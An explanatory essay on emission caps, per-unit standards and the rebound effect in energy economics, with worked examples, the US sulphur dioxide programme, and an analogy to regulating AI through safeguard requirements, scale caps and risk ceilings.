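# Emission caps, technology standards and the rebound effect as an analogy for AI risk

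## Total harm, harm per unit, and two kinds of rule

Environmental economists distinguish rules that make each unit of an activity cleaner from rules that limit total pollution. A fuel-economy requirement for new cars makes each kilometre cleaner but leaves drivers free to drive as far as they like. A national limit on carbon dioxide applies to the total, however many kilometres people drive. When an activity grows, the added pollution can offset the savings from a per-unit rule, but total emissions cannot exceed an enforced limit. Some writers on AI risk similarly worry that developers who make their systems safer will respond by building more powerful systems or releasing them more widely, and so lose part of the safety they gained.

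The arithmetic behind the distinction fits on one line:

**total emissions = activity × emissions per unit of activity**

Activity can mean kilometres driven, kilowatt-hours generated or, for a whole country, gross domestic product (GDP). Economists call emissions per unit of activity the emissions intensity. *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps* (Ellerman and Sue Wing, 2003) rearranges the same relation to define intensity as emissions divided by output. The identity is therefore true by definition and cannot be used on its own to predict anything. People disagree about how one term changes when a rule targets the other.

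Three sorts of environmental rule act on this line:

- A **technology standard** requires particular equipment or practices, whatever the total level of activity. An example is an order that power stations fit scrubbers, which remove pollutants from the exhaust after combustion. It lowers emissions per unit, though the rule itself may contain no figure for emissions at all.
- An **intensity standard** puts a number on emissions per unit, such as grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and lets firms work out how to meet it.
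- An **emissions cap** limits the product of the two terms, the total quantity emitted in a period. Governments often divide the total into permits that firms can trade.

These reduce to two kinds of rule, because technology standards and intensity standards both affect emissions per unit. Ellerman and Sue Wing treat technology mandates as an indirect way of imposing an intensity limit, and they note that intensity limits are by far the more common form in environmental regulation.

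Official classifications often group policies differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2024), in its guidelines for economic analysis, sorts them into command-and-control regulation, market-based approaches, hybrids and voluntary programmes. A market-based policy need not limit total harm, because a rule that lets firms trade can limit harm per unit instead. The early UK Emissions Trading Scheme, as Ellerman and Sue Wing describe it, had one sector of firms with absolute limits and another with intensity limits, and firms could trade between the sectors with some restrictions.

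### A worked example

Suppose 100 units of activity emit 1 tonne each, for a total of 100 tonnes, and a government wants to cut the total to 70. It can impose a standard of 0.7 tonnes per unit, or it can cap the total at 70 tonnes. If activity stays at 100 units, both rules allow 70 tonnes. The table shows the results at other levels of activity.

| Activity (units) | Emissions with no rule (tonnes) | Emissions under a standard of 0.7 (tonnes) | Emissions under a cap of 70 (tonnes) | Intensity under the cap (tonnes per unit) |
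|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 130 | 130 | 91 | 70 | 0.54 |
| 160 | 160 | 112 | 70 | 0.44 |

With activity at 130 units, the standard cuts emissions by 9 tonnes from the starting point, compared with the 30 the government had hoped for. Emissions return to their starting level at just under 143 units, and at 160 units they are higher than before the rule, although every unit is 30% cleaner. The cap keeps emissions at 70 tonnes throughout, but the last column shows that firms must cut intensity further as activity grows, to 0.54 at 130 units. If they cannot get below 0.7, activity cannot exceed 100 units. A cap does not determine how much of the adjustment comes from cleaner production and how much from less production.

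It matters why activity grew. If it would have reached 160 units anyway, the standard works, because emissions are 112 tonnes instead of 160, but it is too weak to meet the target. If activity grew because the cleaner equipment made each unit cheaper, the standard partly offsets its own reduction in emissions. Economists use the term "rebound effect" only for this second case. Total emissions are the same in both cases, so one cannot tell them apart from the total alone.

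In the top row of the table, contrary to the usual intuition, emissions are lower under the standard than under the cap. When activity falls to 60 units, the cap of 70 tonnes no longer binds, meaning that emissions would stay below it anyway, but the standard still does. Ellerman and Sue Wing make this point with a simulation of Germany's carbon emissions in 2010. They set a cap and an intensity limit that would have the same effect if the economy grew at the forecast 2.4% a year, then varied growth. With growth of 3.7%, emissions were 215 million tonnes of carbon under the cap and 255 million under the intensity limit, but the carbon price reached $324 a tonne under the cap, against $173 under the intensity limit. With growth of only 0.7%, the carbon price under the cap fell to zero, while the intensity limit still cost firms $122 a tonne and brought emissions down to 171 million tonnes.

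Either a cap or a standard can be strict or lax, depending on the number the regulator picks and how activity then changes. A binding cap makes the total certain but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain. The case for a cap as the safer choice depends on expecting activity to grow faster than the people who set the standard allowed for.

### Why a per-unit rule does so little about activity

A firm under an intensity standard pays to cut its emissions to the permitted rate but pays nothing for the emissions that remain. Goulder and Parry (2008), in *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, explain that the price of the firm's product therefore covers the running cost of the cleaner technology but not the cost of the remaining pollution. The product is cheaper than it would be under an emissions tax or tradable permits, so customers buy more of it. To reach the same total emissions, the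 regulator has to set a stricter intensity standard and forgo cheap reductions that firms and households could have made by producing and consuming less. Goulder and Parry give the example of fuel-economy rules, which encourage carmakers to improve their cars but give drivers no new reason to drive less. They cite an estimate by Austin and Dinan that cutting petrol use through fuel taxes would cost around 65% less than through tighter fuel-economy rules, partly because the taxes also discourage driving.

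Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song, in *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, trace an older and sharper version of the criticism to work in the 1980s. An intensity limit on an individual firm acts as a subsidy to its output. Under the example's standard of 0.7, a firm that makes one more unit earns the right to emit another 0.7 tonnes. Under a cap it earns no such right and must fit any extra emissions under the cap. They add that the criticism does not apply to a country whose national limit rises and falls with GDP, because no single firm determines GDP.

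A per-unit standard can reduce activity or increase it. Scrubbers only add to a power station's costs, so they raise the price of electricity a little and people use slightly less of it. A more efficient engine makes each kilometre cheaper to drive, which can lead people to drive more. The effect on activity therefore depends on whether the required improvement burdens or benefits the user. The same question applies to AI safeguards, some of which also make a system more useful.

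### Alcott's impact caps

In a 2010 article, the ecological economist Blake Alcott argued that environmental policy should limit damage directly instead of working on its separate causes. He called such limits impact caps. *A panacea to unsustainable consumption?* (Kelly, 2024), a review of research on capping natural resource use, reports that almost all recent work on the subject cites Alcott's article.

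Alcott built his argument on a formula that environmental scientists often use, I = PAT:

**impact = population × affluence × technology**

Impact is pollution or the depletion of a resource. Affluence is the quantity of goods and services each person consumes, and technology is the impact of producing one unit of them. Population times affluence is total activity, so the formula is the identity from above with activity split into two factors. Ten people who each consume ten units, at 1 tonne per unit, cause 100 tonnes of emissions. If better technology cuts emissions to 0.7 tonnes per unit and each person then consumes 13 units, they cause 91 tonnes.

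Alcott argues that the three factors in the formula are connected, so a government that reduces one of them will not necessarily reduce impact. *Population and a Dose of Common Sense* points out that a rise in affluence can offset a fall in population, and the reverse. *The Easy Way Out of Rebound Effects* (Alcott, 2018) goes through the policies one by one, and the offset nearly always works through prices. If steelmakers use less energy per tonne, steel gets cheaper and they sell more of it. If some people choose to consume less, demand and prices fall, and other people buy what the first group no longer buys. Smaller populations work the same way, since each remaining person can afford more.

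A cap fixes total impact first, so people and firms have to adjust population, affluence and technology to stay within it. Alcott expects them to do so through greater efficiency, some frugality and perhaps smaller families. He writes that caps solve the problem "by definition", but thinks that changing those three factors directly may never reduce the total.

The formula and some ordinary economics show that the other factors *can* offset gains in one factor, which is hard to dispute. The much stronger claim that they will offset those gains more or less completely is empirical, and the price mechanism alone does not establish it. When frugal consumers buy less and the price falls, producers normally supply less too, so consumption recovers only part of the way. It returns to its original level only if producers keep supplying the same quantity at the lower price. Alcott's answer is that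 those who claim real savings from efficiency should have to demonstrate them. That is reasonable to ask of a policy, but it doesn't show that the savings are zero.

A cap limits the total "by definition" only if somebody can count the total and stop people from exceeding it. Kelly's review notes that a cap on all resource use taken together would be hard to enforce, because it is almost impossible to monitor the extraction and movement of every material. Caps on single resources are more workable, but only where the state has the power to enforce them and can monitor the resource at the point where the cap applies, such as the mine or the border. Kelly found caps on carbon, sulphur and fisheries, but none on minerals. Kallis and Martinez-Alier, who were sympathetic to caps, had made a related point in their reply to Alcott, *Caps yes, but how?* (2010). They argued that designing and enforcing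 a cap is far from simple, and that someone has to hold the power to do it. Alcott's argument gives a reason to want to limit the total, but doesn't show that this is always possible.

### The same line for AI

For AI the identity becomes:

**expected harm = scale × expected harm per unit of scale**

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability. Scale means how capable an AI system is, how widely people use it and how much autonomy they give it. Scale is much vaguer than kilometres or kilowatt-hours, and its three parts have no common unit.

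A **safeguard requirement** requires a developer to apply a given safety measure, such as a test before release or a filter on dangerous requests. It corresponds to a technology standard because it acts on harm per unit and does not limit scale. A regulator could also set the equivalent of an intensity standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers per million requests. A developer could meet that standard even if the number of requests doubled.

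A **scale cap** limits an AI input or activity, such as the computing power used to train a system or the extent of its deployment. It limits scale but not harm per unit, so it is closer to a limit on kilometres driven than to an emissions cap. Its weakness is the opposite of a technology standard's, because total harm can still grow through a rise in harm per unit. If a rule holds scale at 100 units and developers drop their safeguards, so that harm per unit rises from 0.7 to 1.2, expected harm rises from 70 to 120 without anyone breaking the cap.

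The true counterpart of the emissions cap is a **risk ceiling**, a limit on the total probability of catastrophe that a developer or an industry may impose. Under a risk ceiling, a developer could increase scale only by making the system correspondingly safer, just as firms in the example could reach 130 units only by cutting emissions to 0.54 tonnes per unit. Kelly's objection applies with more force here than to minerals, because a regulator can weigh ore at the mine but has no comparable way to measure the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. The main reason to consider capping scale at all is that a regulator can measure computing power.

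The comparison between emission rules and AI rules has no single founding text. It combines the environmental economics above with a small literature on risk compensation, the riskier behaviour that people adopt because a safety measure has made it less dangerous. The standard example is a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to AI developers. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, ones.

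The price mechanism that Alcott relies on connects the two halves. In the post's simple model of a single developer, safety work in effect lowers the price of capability, much as a better engine lowers the price of a kilometre. The post describes formal public work on the subject as relatively scarce. It mentions a 2023 informal discussion by Guest and colleagues, who call it "the dangerous valley problem", and several papers by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and others on competing firms. The post leaves open whether risk compensation in AI is large or small.

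## How the rebound effect works and how large it is

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, a book about the probable exhaustion of Britain's coal mines. He argued that more efficient engines would use up the coal sooner, because they would make power cheaper and so help industry to grow until Britain burned more coal than before.

The argument came back after the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments began to promote energy efficiency. In 1980 the economist Daniel Khazzoom questioned the savings that officials expected from efficiency standards for household appliances, and Leonard Brookes argued along similar lines about whole economies. In 1992 Harry Saunders named the claim that efficiency gains raise total energy use the "Khazzoom-Brookes postulate". He showed that a standard model of economic growth could produce that result, which is weak evidence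 that it happens in real economies. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, recalls that Steve Sorrell reviewed the case in 2009 and found mostly rhetoric, anecdotes and restrictive models such as Saunders's. Sorrell still thought that rebound across a whole economy was probably larger than people usually assumed.

To measure rebound, economists compare the saving that actually happened with the saving they would expect if everybody carried on as before:

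**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 of them. If its owner runs it more and uses up 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10%. A rebound of 100% cancels the whole saving, and a larger one is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox. Rebound can also be negative, which means that energy use falls by more than expected.

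### Direct rebound

Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became more efficient. A driver with a more efficient engine may drive further because driving now costs less relative to other purchases, and because the fuel savings leave the driver with more money to spend.

The size of the effect follows from how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose fuel costs *p* per litre and a car travels *ε* kilometres on a litre, so that each kilometre costs *p/ε*. Let *η* be the price elasticity of demand for driving, written here as a positive number: when the cost of a kilometre falls by 1%, people drive about *η*% more. If *η* is the same at every price, then

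**kilometres = k × (p/ε)^(−η)**

where *k* is a constant that reflects everything else that affects driving. Fuel use is kilometres divided by *ε*, so

**fuel = k × p^(−η) × ε^(η − 1)**

If the price of fuel stays the same, fuel use is therefore proportional to efficiency raised to the power (*η* − 1). Doubling efficiency multiplies fuel use by 2^(*η* − 1).

| Price elasticity η | Change in kilometres | Change in fuel use | Rebound |
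|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | +15% | −43% | 15% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +100% | none | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

If the cost of driving didn't affect how far people drive, doubling fuel efficiency would halve fuel use. With an elasticity of 0.2, fuel use falls by 43% instead. At an elasticity of 1, people drive twice as far and use as much fuel as before. Above 1, a 1% fall in the cost of driving makes people drive more than 1% further. Only then does direct rebound alone increase fuel use and produce the Jevons paradox.

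For small improvements in efficiency, the direct rebound equals the price elasticity, *η*. An engine that is 1% more efficient should save about 1% of the fuel, but people drive *η*% further, which cancels a fraction *η* of the saving. Economists have estimated price elasticities for decades, so they can use those estimates for the direct rebound too. For a doubling of efficiency at an elasticity of 0.2, the table gives a rebound of 15% rather than 20%, because the full formula is not linear.

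Colmenares, Löschel and Madlener list the shortcut's assumptions in *The Rebound Effect and its representation in Climate and Energy models*. The price of energy must stay constant, and people must respond to a more efficient engine exactly as they would to cheaper fuel. If the estimate comes from demand for a fuel, that fuel should also serve only one purpose. The second assumption is doubtful. Gillingham found in earlier work that drivers respond less to efficiency than to fuel prices, perhaps because they notice the price whenever they pay for fuel. Other researchers found no difference, or a stronger response to efficiency. The derivation above also holds *η* constant over a doubling of efficiency, although people who already drive everywhere they want to go have little reason to drive further, however cheap driving becomes.

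Measured elasticities for driving are well below 1. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated how the distance Americans drive responds in the short run to the cost of driving. Gillingham and colleagues report their elasticity as 0.045, which implies a direct rebound of 4.5%. At that value, doubling the efficiency of cars would still cut fuel use by about 48%. A German study by Manuel Frondel and Colin Vance found an elasticity ten times higher, 0.458. Gillingham and colleagues point out that Germany has better public transport and more expensive petrol, so drivers there have more opportunity and more reason to adjust. In the studies Gillingham and colleagues consider most reliable, which cover driving, petrol and household electricity in rich countries, direct rebound runs from about 5% to 40% and is mostly below 25%. Estimates for poorer countries fall in a similar range, even though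 one might expect more unmet demand there. The data behind those estimates are much weaker.

These are responses over the short or medium term. Over a longer period, people can buy a different car or move further from work, so the full response is probably larger. Gillingham and colleagues exclude long-run estimates because nearly all of them depend on strong statistical assumptions. Their range may therefore be too low, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

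### Improvements that cost nothing and improvements that a rule imposes

The discussion so far assumes that an engine becomes more efficient at no cost and otherwise stays the same. Gillingham and colleagues call this a zero-cost breakthrough. They distinguish it from a policy-induced improvement, where a government requires manufacturers to raise efficiency, which may also raise the product's price and change its size or quality. People respond to all these changes at once. A price elasticity measures only their response to lower running costs, so it isn't enough on its own to forecast the effect of an efficiency rule.

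The rebound effect is hard to isolate when a more efficient product is also better in other ways. Lucas Davis studied a field trial in which households received new, efficient clothes washers, and estimated a price elasticity of only 0.06. The households washed more clothes, mainly by putting more into each load. But the new washers were also larger and gentler on clothes, so the households may have washed more because the machines were better rather than because they were cheaper to run.

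In Mexico, other changes that came with the efficient appliances seem to have offset most of the energy saving. Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler studied a government programme that offered cash payments and subsidised loans to households that replaced old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7% after a household replaced its refrigerator, and it rose after a household replaced its air conditioner. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new refrigerators may have been much larger and the new air conditioners quieter. The payments also left households with more money to spend. The result matters for judging the programme, whatever caused it, but it is weak evidence about rebound in the narrow sense, because a household that buys a bigger refrigerator with a government subsidy is not reacting only to cheaper cooling.

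Energy savings can fall short of forecasts even when people don't change their behaviour. Colmenares and colleagues include a field experiment by Meredith Fowlie and others on heating improvements in the homes of low-income families in Michigan. Engineers had forecast more than three times the saving that the families made. Yet the researchers found no significant rise in indoor temperature, so the families had not used the improvements to keep their homes warmer. The forecasts were too optimistic, and it would have been wrong to attribute the whole shortfall to rebound.

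The size of the rebound also depends on what an imposed improvement costs. Fullerton and Ta (2020), in *Costs of energy efficiency mandates can reverse the sign of rebound*, compare free and compulsory efficiency gains in one model. Its households are identical and well-informed, and they buy energy, more or less efficient appliances and cars, and everything else. A free improvement makes them richer, and they spend some of the gain on more heating, cooling and driving. With plausible numbers, rebound is 12% of the direct saving. When the government instead tightens an existing efficiency standard, households have to buy more efficiency than they would choose. This makes them poorer, so they buy less of everything, including goods that take energy to make. With the same numbers, total rebound is zero or slightly negative.

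Improving fuel economy costs more as standards get stricter. In the engineering estimates that Fullerton and Ta use for a midsize petrol car, one more mile per gallon costs $68 when the car already does 36.5 miles per gallon, and $153 when it does 52.1. They criticize US regulators for assuming a 20% rebound when assessing fuel-economy standards. That figure comes from studies of how people respond to cheaper driving, which leave out the higher price of the car.

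The model is illustrative and assumes that households already make good choices. If people instead overlook efficient appliances that would save them money, a standard can make them better off, much as a free improvement in efficiency would, and the rebound becomes positive again. The sign of the rebound from a real standard therefore depends on how often people make that mistake, which has long been disputed.

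Fullerton and Ta also find a case in which backfire is the expected result. If a strict efficiency standard is already in force and someone invents a cheaper way to meet it, households stay at the required level because they were only buying that much efficiency to comply. The invention saves no energy directly, but households spend part of the money they save on things that use energy, so total energy use rises.

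An AI safeguard that costs a developer money and gives users nothing resembles the strict standard, and may well reduce both scale and harm per unit. A cheaper way to comply with a safeguard requirement that already binds resembles the invention, because it leaves the developer with more money to spend on scale without making any system safer.

### Beyond the product itself

Indirect rebound occurs when a household that spends less on petrol spends the money on something else. Much of the energy saving is lost if the money goes on a flight, but very little if it goes on books. Gillingham and colleagues report that most recent studies put indirect rebound at roughly 5 to 15%. It can even be negative, because producing and delivering a pound's worth of fuel uses more energy than supplying a pound's worth of most other goods.

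Mona Chitnis and Steve Sorrell estimated the combined direct and indirect rebound for British households. According to Stern, their estimates were 41% for more efficient use of gas, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel. The vehicle fuel figure is far above what most of the driving studies imply, and it does not include any effect on the wider economy.

Rebound in energy and rebound in emissions can also differ widely. Bye and colleagues modelled more efficient energy use in Scandinavian households and found an energy rebound of about 40% but a carbon rebound of more than 100%, meaning that energy use fell while carbon emissions rose. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) explains that the electricity there was already low in carbon, so saving it avoided few emissions, and the money saved went into activities that emit more.

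Economy-wide rebound adds the changes in prices, wages and growth that follow when many people become more efficient at once. One of these is the price mechanism behind Alcott's argument for impact caps. If American cars need less petrol, the world price of oil falls and people elsewhere buy more of it. For a small change, the share of the saving lost this way is

**price effect = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)**

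with both elasticities written as positive numbers. If demand has an elasticity of 0.4 and supply an elasticity of 1, the loss is 29%. If demand is more responsive, at 0.6, and producers keep pumping almost whatever the price, with a supply elasticity of 0.2, the loss is 75%. Gillingham and colleagues report almost the same figures, 30% and 76%. They think 20 to 30% is most likely for oil, because over the years producers do respond to price. As long as producers respond at all, the loss stays below 100%, so cheaper oil by itself can't cause backfire.

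Backfire on the scale Jevons had in mind requires efficiency to make the economy grow in a way that uses more energy. Investors might move capital into energy-intensive industries because those have become more profitable. An improvement might spread from one industry to another, as when carmakers borrow lightweight materials from aircraft, though this could lower energy use as easily as raise it. In a recession, the money people save on energy might also put idle workers back to work.

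Saunders's model gives a compact formula for rebound in production. If firms can adjust their use of energy but not yet their stock of machinery, then

**rebound = σ ÷ (1 − s)**

Here *s* is the share of energy in total costs. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms use more energy in place of labour and machinery when energy becomes relatively cheap. With energy at 10% of costs, a *σ* of 0.6 gives a rebound of 67%, and a *σ* of 1 gives 111%. Backfire begins at a *σ* of 0.9. Stern says some research places *σ* between 0.6 and 1, but there is no consensus on its value. The rebound is somewhat larger when firms also have time to expand their machinery, rising from 78% to 83% in his example with *σ* at 0.7.

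### The dispute over the total

In a 2018 working paper, Colmenares and colleagues reviewed 118 recent studies, of which only 25 calculate a rebound. The average was 58%, with a standard deviation of 58%. When they added studies that measure rebound in greenhouse gases, the average fell to 43% and the standard deviation to 55%. Because the spread is as wide as the average, 58% is a poor guess for any particular case. The studies also don't all measure the same thing. They differ in country, fuel and method, and some cover only direct rebound while others try to cover every kind.

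Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of rebound across whole economies. Of these, 21 use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how households, firms and markets adjust to one another. Most of the 33 studies estimate rebound at 50% or more, and Brockway and colleagues conclude that it may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. If so, many official scenarios underestimate future energy demand, because their models leave out several of the ways rebound occurs.

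The agreement among the simulations is less reassuring because nearly all of them assume that efficiency improves for free, the assumption Fullerton and Ta object to. Their results also depend heavily on the inputs. In a model of Spain, the main estimate was 87%, but other plausible inputs gave anything from 15% to 230%. Rebound was over 130% in a model of Scotland and around 30% in one of the whole United Kingdom, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity to England and Wales. When Scottish power gets cheaper, Scotland sells more of it. That counts as backfire in Scotland, but some of the extra power may replace power that England would otherwise have generated.

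Estimates from historical data avoid some of these choices. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern used monthly US figures from 1992 to 2016 on energy use, energy prices and GDP. They treated the part of each change in energy use that prices and GDP could not explain as a change in efficiency. They found that energy use dropped sharply after efficiency improved, but the saving later disappeared entirely, which is a rebound of about 100%. Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin fitted a growth model to US data for 1960 to 2011, compared it with a version of history in which efficiency never improved, and estimated a rebound of 102%.

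Stern, who co-wrote the first of these studies, calls the Rausch and Schwerin estimate probably the most credible so far, but he concedes that one can easily doubt whether either study isolated an improvement in efficiency. His own study counts as an efficiency gain whatever the other variables leave unexplained. If something else lowered energy use for a while and then wore off, it would look just like an efficiency gain followed by complete rebound. In Rausch and Schwerin's model, cheaper machinery is a main source of higher efficiency, and it always raises energy use, whatever numbers go into the model, so a good part of the estimated rebound is built into the model.

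Derek Lemoine's model of the US economy gives a much lower rebound, 38%, for an efficiency gain in every sector. He assumes that firms find it hard to replace other inputs with energy, with an average *σ* of 0.33. Saunders's formula gives 37% for the same *σ*, with energy again at 10% of costs. The two models differ in many other ways, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about the value of *σ*, which is poorly measured.

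Long-run trends seem to support the higher estimates. Arthur van Benthem found that developing countries use about as much energy per unit of income as today's rich countries did when they were equally poor, even though the cars and appliances they buy are far more efficient. Jeffrey Tsao and colleagues found that people have spent a constant share of GDP on lighting for three centuries, while lamps improved enormously. Neither finding shows that efficiency caused the extra use, because people also buy more energy-hungry goods when they get richer for other reasons. Robert Hart tried to separate the effects of efficiency and income with a model based on data from rich countries. He attributed a rebound of 50% to efficiency and the rest of the extra use to rising incomes.

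Gillingham and colleagues use this point about causes to argue against backfire. They say that proving backfire would require two copies of the world, one with the efficiency gain and one without, so they instead estimate total rebound from its parts. Direct and indirect rebound together usually come to 20 to 40%, and the price effect alone cannot cancel a saving. Growth could push the total into backfire only if people and firms readily used energy in place of other things. Gillingham and colleagues doubt this, because nobody wants energy for its own sake, and a driver, for example, needs a car as well as petrol. Their guess, which they call subjective, is that total rebound rarely exceeds 60%, with 30% from households, 25% from prices and 5% from growth.

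The last of those figures is the weakest. To support it, Gillingham and colleagues cite a model by Goulder and others that sets *σ* at 0.8, which is below 1 and so makes energy more a complement to other inputs than a substitute for them. But in Saunders's formula, a *σ* of 0.8 gives a rebound of 89%. It is fair to object that his model has a single product and a fixed energy price. Still, the rebound can be large even when energy is a complement, and Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of efficiency on innovation and productivity is mostly unknown. Their paper also predates the two American estimates of around 100%.

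The case against backfire is strong for a single product in a rich country, where backfire would require elasticities several times larger than most researchers find. For whole economies, the evidence supports a large partial rebound, quite possibly more than half of the expected energy savings. Backfire remains possible there, especially when energy producers become more efficient, since that directly lowers the price of energy. Lemoine estimates rebound in the energy supply sector at 80%. Nobody has established the Jevons paradox as a general law of economics.

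### Why the extra use counts as a benefit

Economists who study welfare see rebound as more than a lost energy saving. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, the working paper behind their later article, say that treating rebound as an evil is perhaps the largest misconception about it. That view assumes the goal is to use as little energy as possible, when it should be to make people better off. Someone who chooses to drive further because driving got cheaper presumably values the trip at more than it costs.

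Suppose a better engine cuts the cost of fuel from 10 cents a kilometre to 5, and a driver who used to cover 10,000 kilometres a year now covers 11,500. Each of the extra 1,500 kilometres is worth at least 5 cents to the driver, but less than 10, because the driver didn't travel them at the old price. After paying for fuel, the driver gains an average of about 2 cents on each. The extra driving therefore does more good than harm if the exhaust, noise and congestion from each extra kilometre cost other people 1 cent, but not if they cost 4 cents. Even at 4 cents, the better engine may be worth having, because the original 10,000 kilometres now take half the fuel.

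Gillingham and colleagues therefore advise governments not to design policies against rebound, and to count the extra use among the benefits of an efficiency policy unless the harm to others is severe. The advice is sound, but a government can follow it only if it knows roughly how much harm an extra kilometre of driving does to people outside the car.

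## What an emissions cap fixes, and what it does not

When extra activity seriously harms other people, a government may prefer to fix total emissions and let activity adjust. The usual way to do this is to issue a limited number of tradable permits and require every firm to hand in one for each tonne it emits. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that would find cuts expensive.

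### A permit market, step by step

Suppose a country's power stations would emit 100 tonnes without a limit, and the government issues 70 permits for one tonne each. The cheapest tonne costs $2 to avoid, the next $4 and so on, so that the thirtieth costs $60. The permit price then settles at about $60. If it were much higher, some operator would avoid another tonne and sell a permit. If it were lower, the operator facing the $60 cut would buy a permit instead.

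Then an engineer invents a boiler that burns 10% less coal for the same electricity, at no extra cost.

1. Emissions before any other cuts drop from 100 tonnes to 90.
2. At the old price of $60 the stations would still avoid 30 tonnes, so they would emit 60 and need only 60 permits. Ten permits have no buyer.
3. The permit price falls, and the stations give up their most expensive cuts because buying a permit now costs less.
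4. The price settles at about $40, where the stations avoid 20 tonnes instead of 30 and use all 70 permits.

Total emissions are 70 tonnes before and after the boiler, but the boiler saves the country money. The stations save coal, and they now spend $420 on cutting emissions instead of $930.

Any rebound changes the permit price but not the stations' total emissions, which stay at 70 tonnes. If cheaper electricity leads people to use 3% more of it, emissions before other cuts are about 93 tonnes and the price settles near $46. If people used 20% more, which would be backfire, emissions before other cuts would be 108 tonnes and the permit price would rise to $76, higher than before the invention.

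Total emissions fall only if the improvement is large enough to bring them below the cap by itself. With a boiler that burned 35% less coal, and no rebound, the stations would emit 65 tonnes. Five permits would go unused, the permit price would drop to almost nothing, and any further improvement would lower emissions.

### The same boiler under a standard

A government could also have reached 70 tonnes by requiring every station to fit a scrubber that removes 30% of its emissions, or by limiting emissions to 0.7 tonnes per unit of electricity. Suppose the stations generate 100 units before the new boiler arrives and 103 afterwards.

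| Rule | Emissions per unit with the new boiler (tonnes) | Total emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubber that removes 30% | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Limit of 0.7 tonnes per unit | 0.70 | 72.1 |
| Cap of 70 tonnes | 0.68 | 70.0 |

The technology standard gives the lowest total because the scrubber still removes 30% of a smaller quantity. Emissions fall by 5.1 tonnes instead of the expected 7, a rebound of 27%.

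Under the intensity standard, emissions go up. The stations used to have to remove 30% of their emissions to meet the limit, but with the new boiler they only have to remove 22%. They can run their scrubbers less or burn dirtier coal and still emit 0.7 tonnes per unit, while selling more units. A cheaper way to comply causes the same problem in Fullerton and Ta's model of efficiency mandates.

The example assumes that the stations use all the slack a rule gives them, though some might keep a scrubber running at full power because they have already paid for it. The example also assumes that electricity use grows equally under each rule. Even so, a cap is clearly not always the best way to turn new technology into lower emissions, because a binding cap keeps the total from rising but also from falling until the government issues fewer permits.

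### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

The United States has used both kinds of rule against sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power stations that causes acid rain. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 led to a rule that in effect required scrubbers on new coal-fired plants, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. The rule did not apply to existing plants, and it did not limit total national emissions.

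Congress added a cap in 1990, and *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reviews its first two decades. From 1995 the law required large cuts from the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 it capped the combined emissions of about 3,200 units, nearly all the fossil-fuelled plants in the continental United States, at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Plants metered their emissions continuously at the smokestack. An operator without enough permits had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton, about seven times the price of a permit at the 2004 auction, and almost all operators complied.

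Between 1990 and 2004, power plants cut their emissions by 36%, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, while generating 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions per unit of coal power therefore fell by almost half. If a standard had instead cut emissions per unit by 36%, total emissions would have fallen by only 20% with the same growth in generation.

Emissions in 2004 were still above 8.95 million tons, although the full cap had applied for four years. Utilities had cut more than they needed to in the early years and saved, or banked, the spare permits for later. A cap with banking limits total emissions over many years, so emissions in a single year can exceed the annual cap. Annual emissions fell to 8.95 million tons in 2007.

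The cap did not cause all of the reduction. Two laws, in 1976 and 1980, let American railways set their own rates, and the cost of carrying coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to power stations in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. That coal is cheap to mine and low in sulphur. Power stations began switching to it before the programme started, and emissions from the units the cap later covered were already falling from 1985 to 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins cite an estimate that attributes about a third of the reductions in the programme's early years to cheaper rail freight and the other two-thirds to the permit system.

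Cheap low-sulphur coal also explains much of the cap's advantage over a scrubber requirement. Of the 263 units in the first phase, 52% complied mainly by switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it in, and these units produced 59% of the reductions. Only about 10% installed scrubbers, which produced 28%. If every unit had been required to install scrubbers, utilities would have had little reason to look for cleaner coal. Estimates of how much less the cap cost than more prescriptive rules range from 15% to 90%, partly because researchers compared it with different hypothetical rules over different periods. The programme is good evidence that a well-metered cap can limit emissions while activity grows, but its exact savings are unknown.

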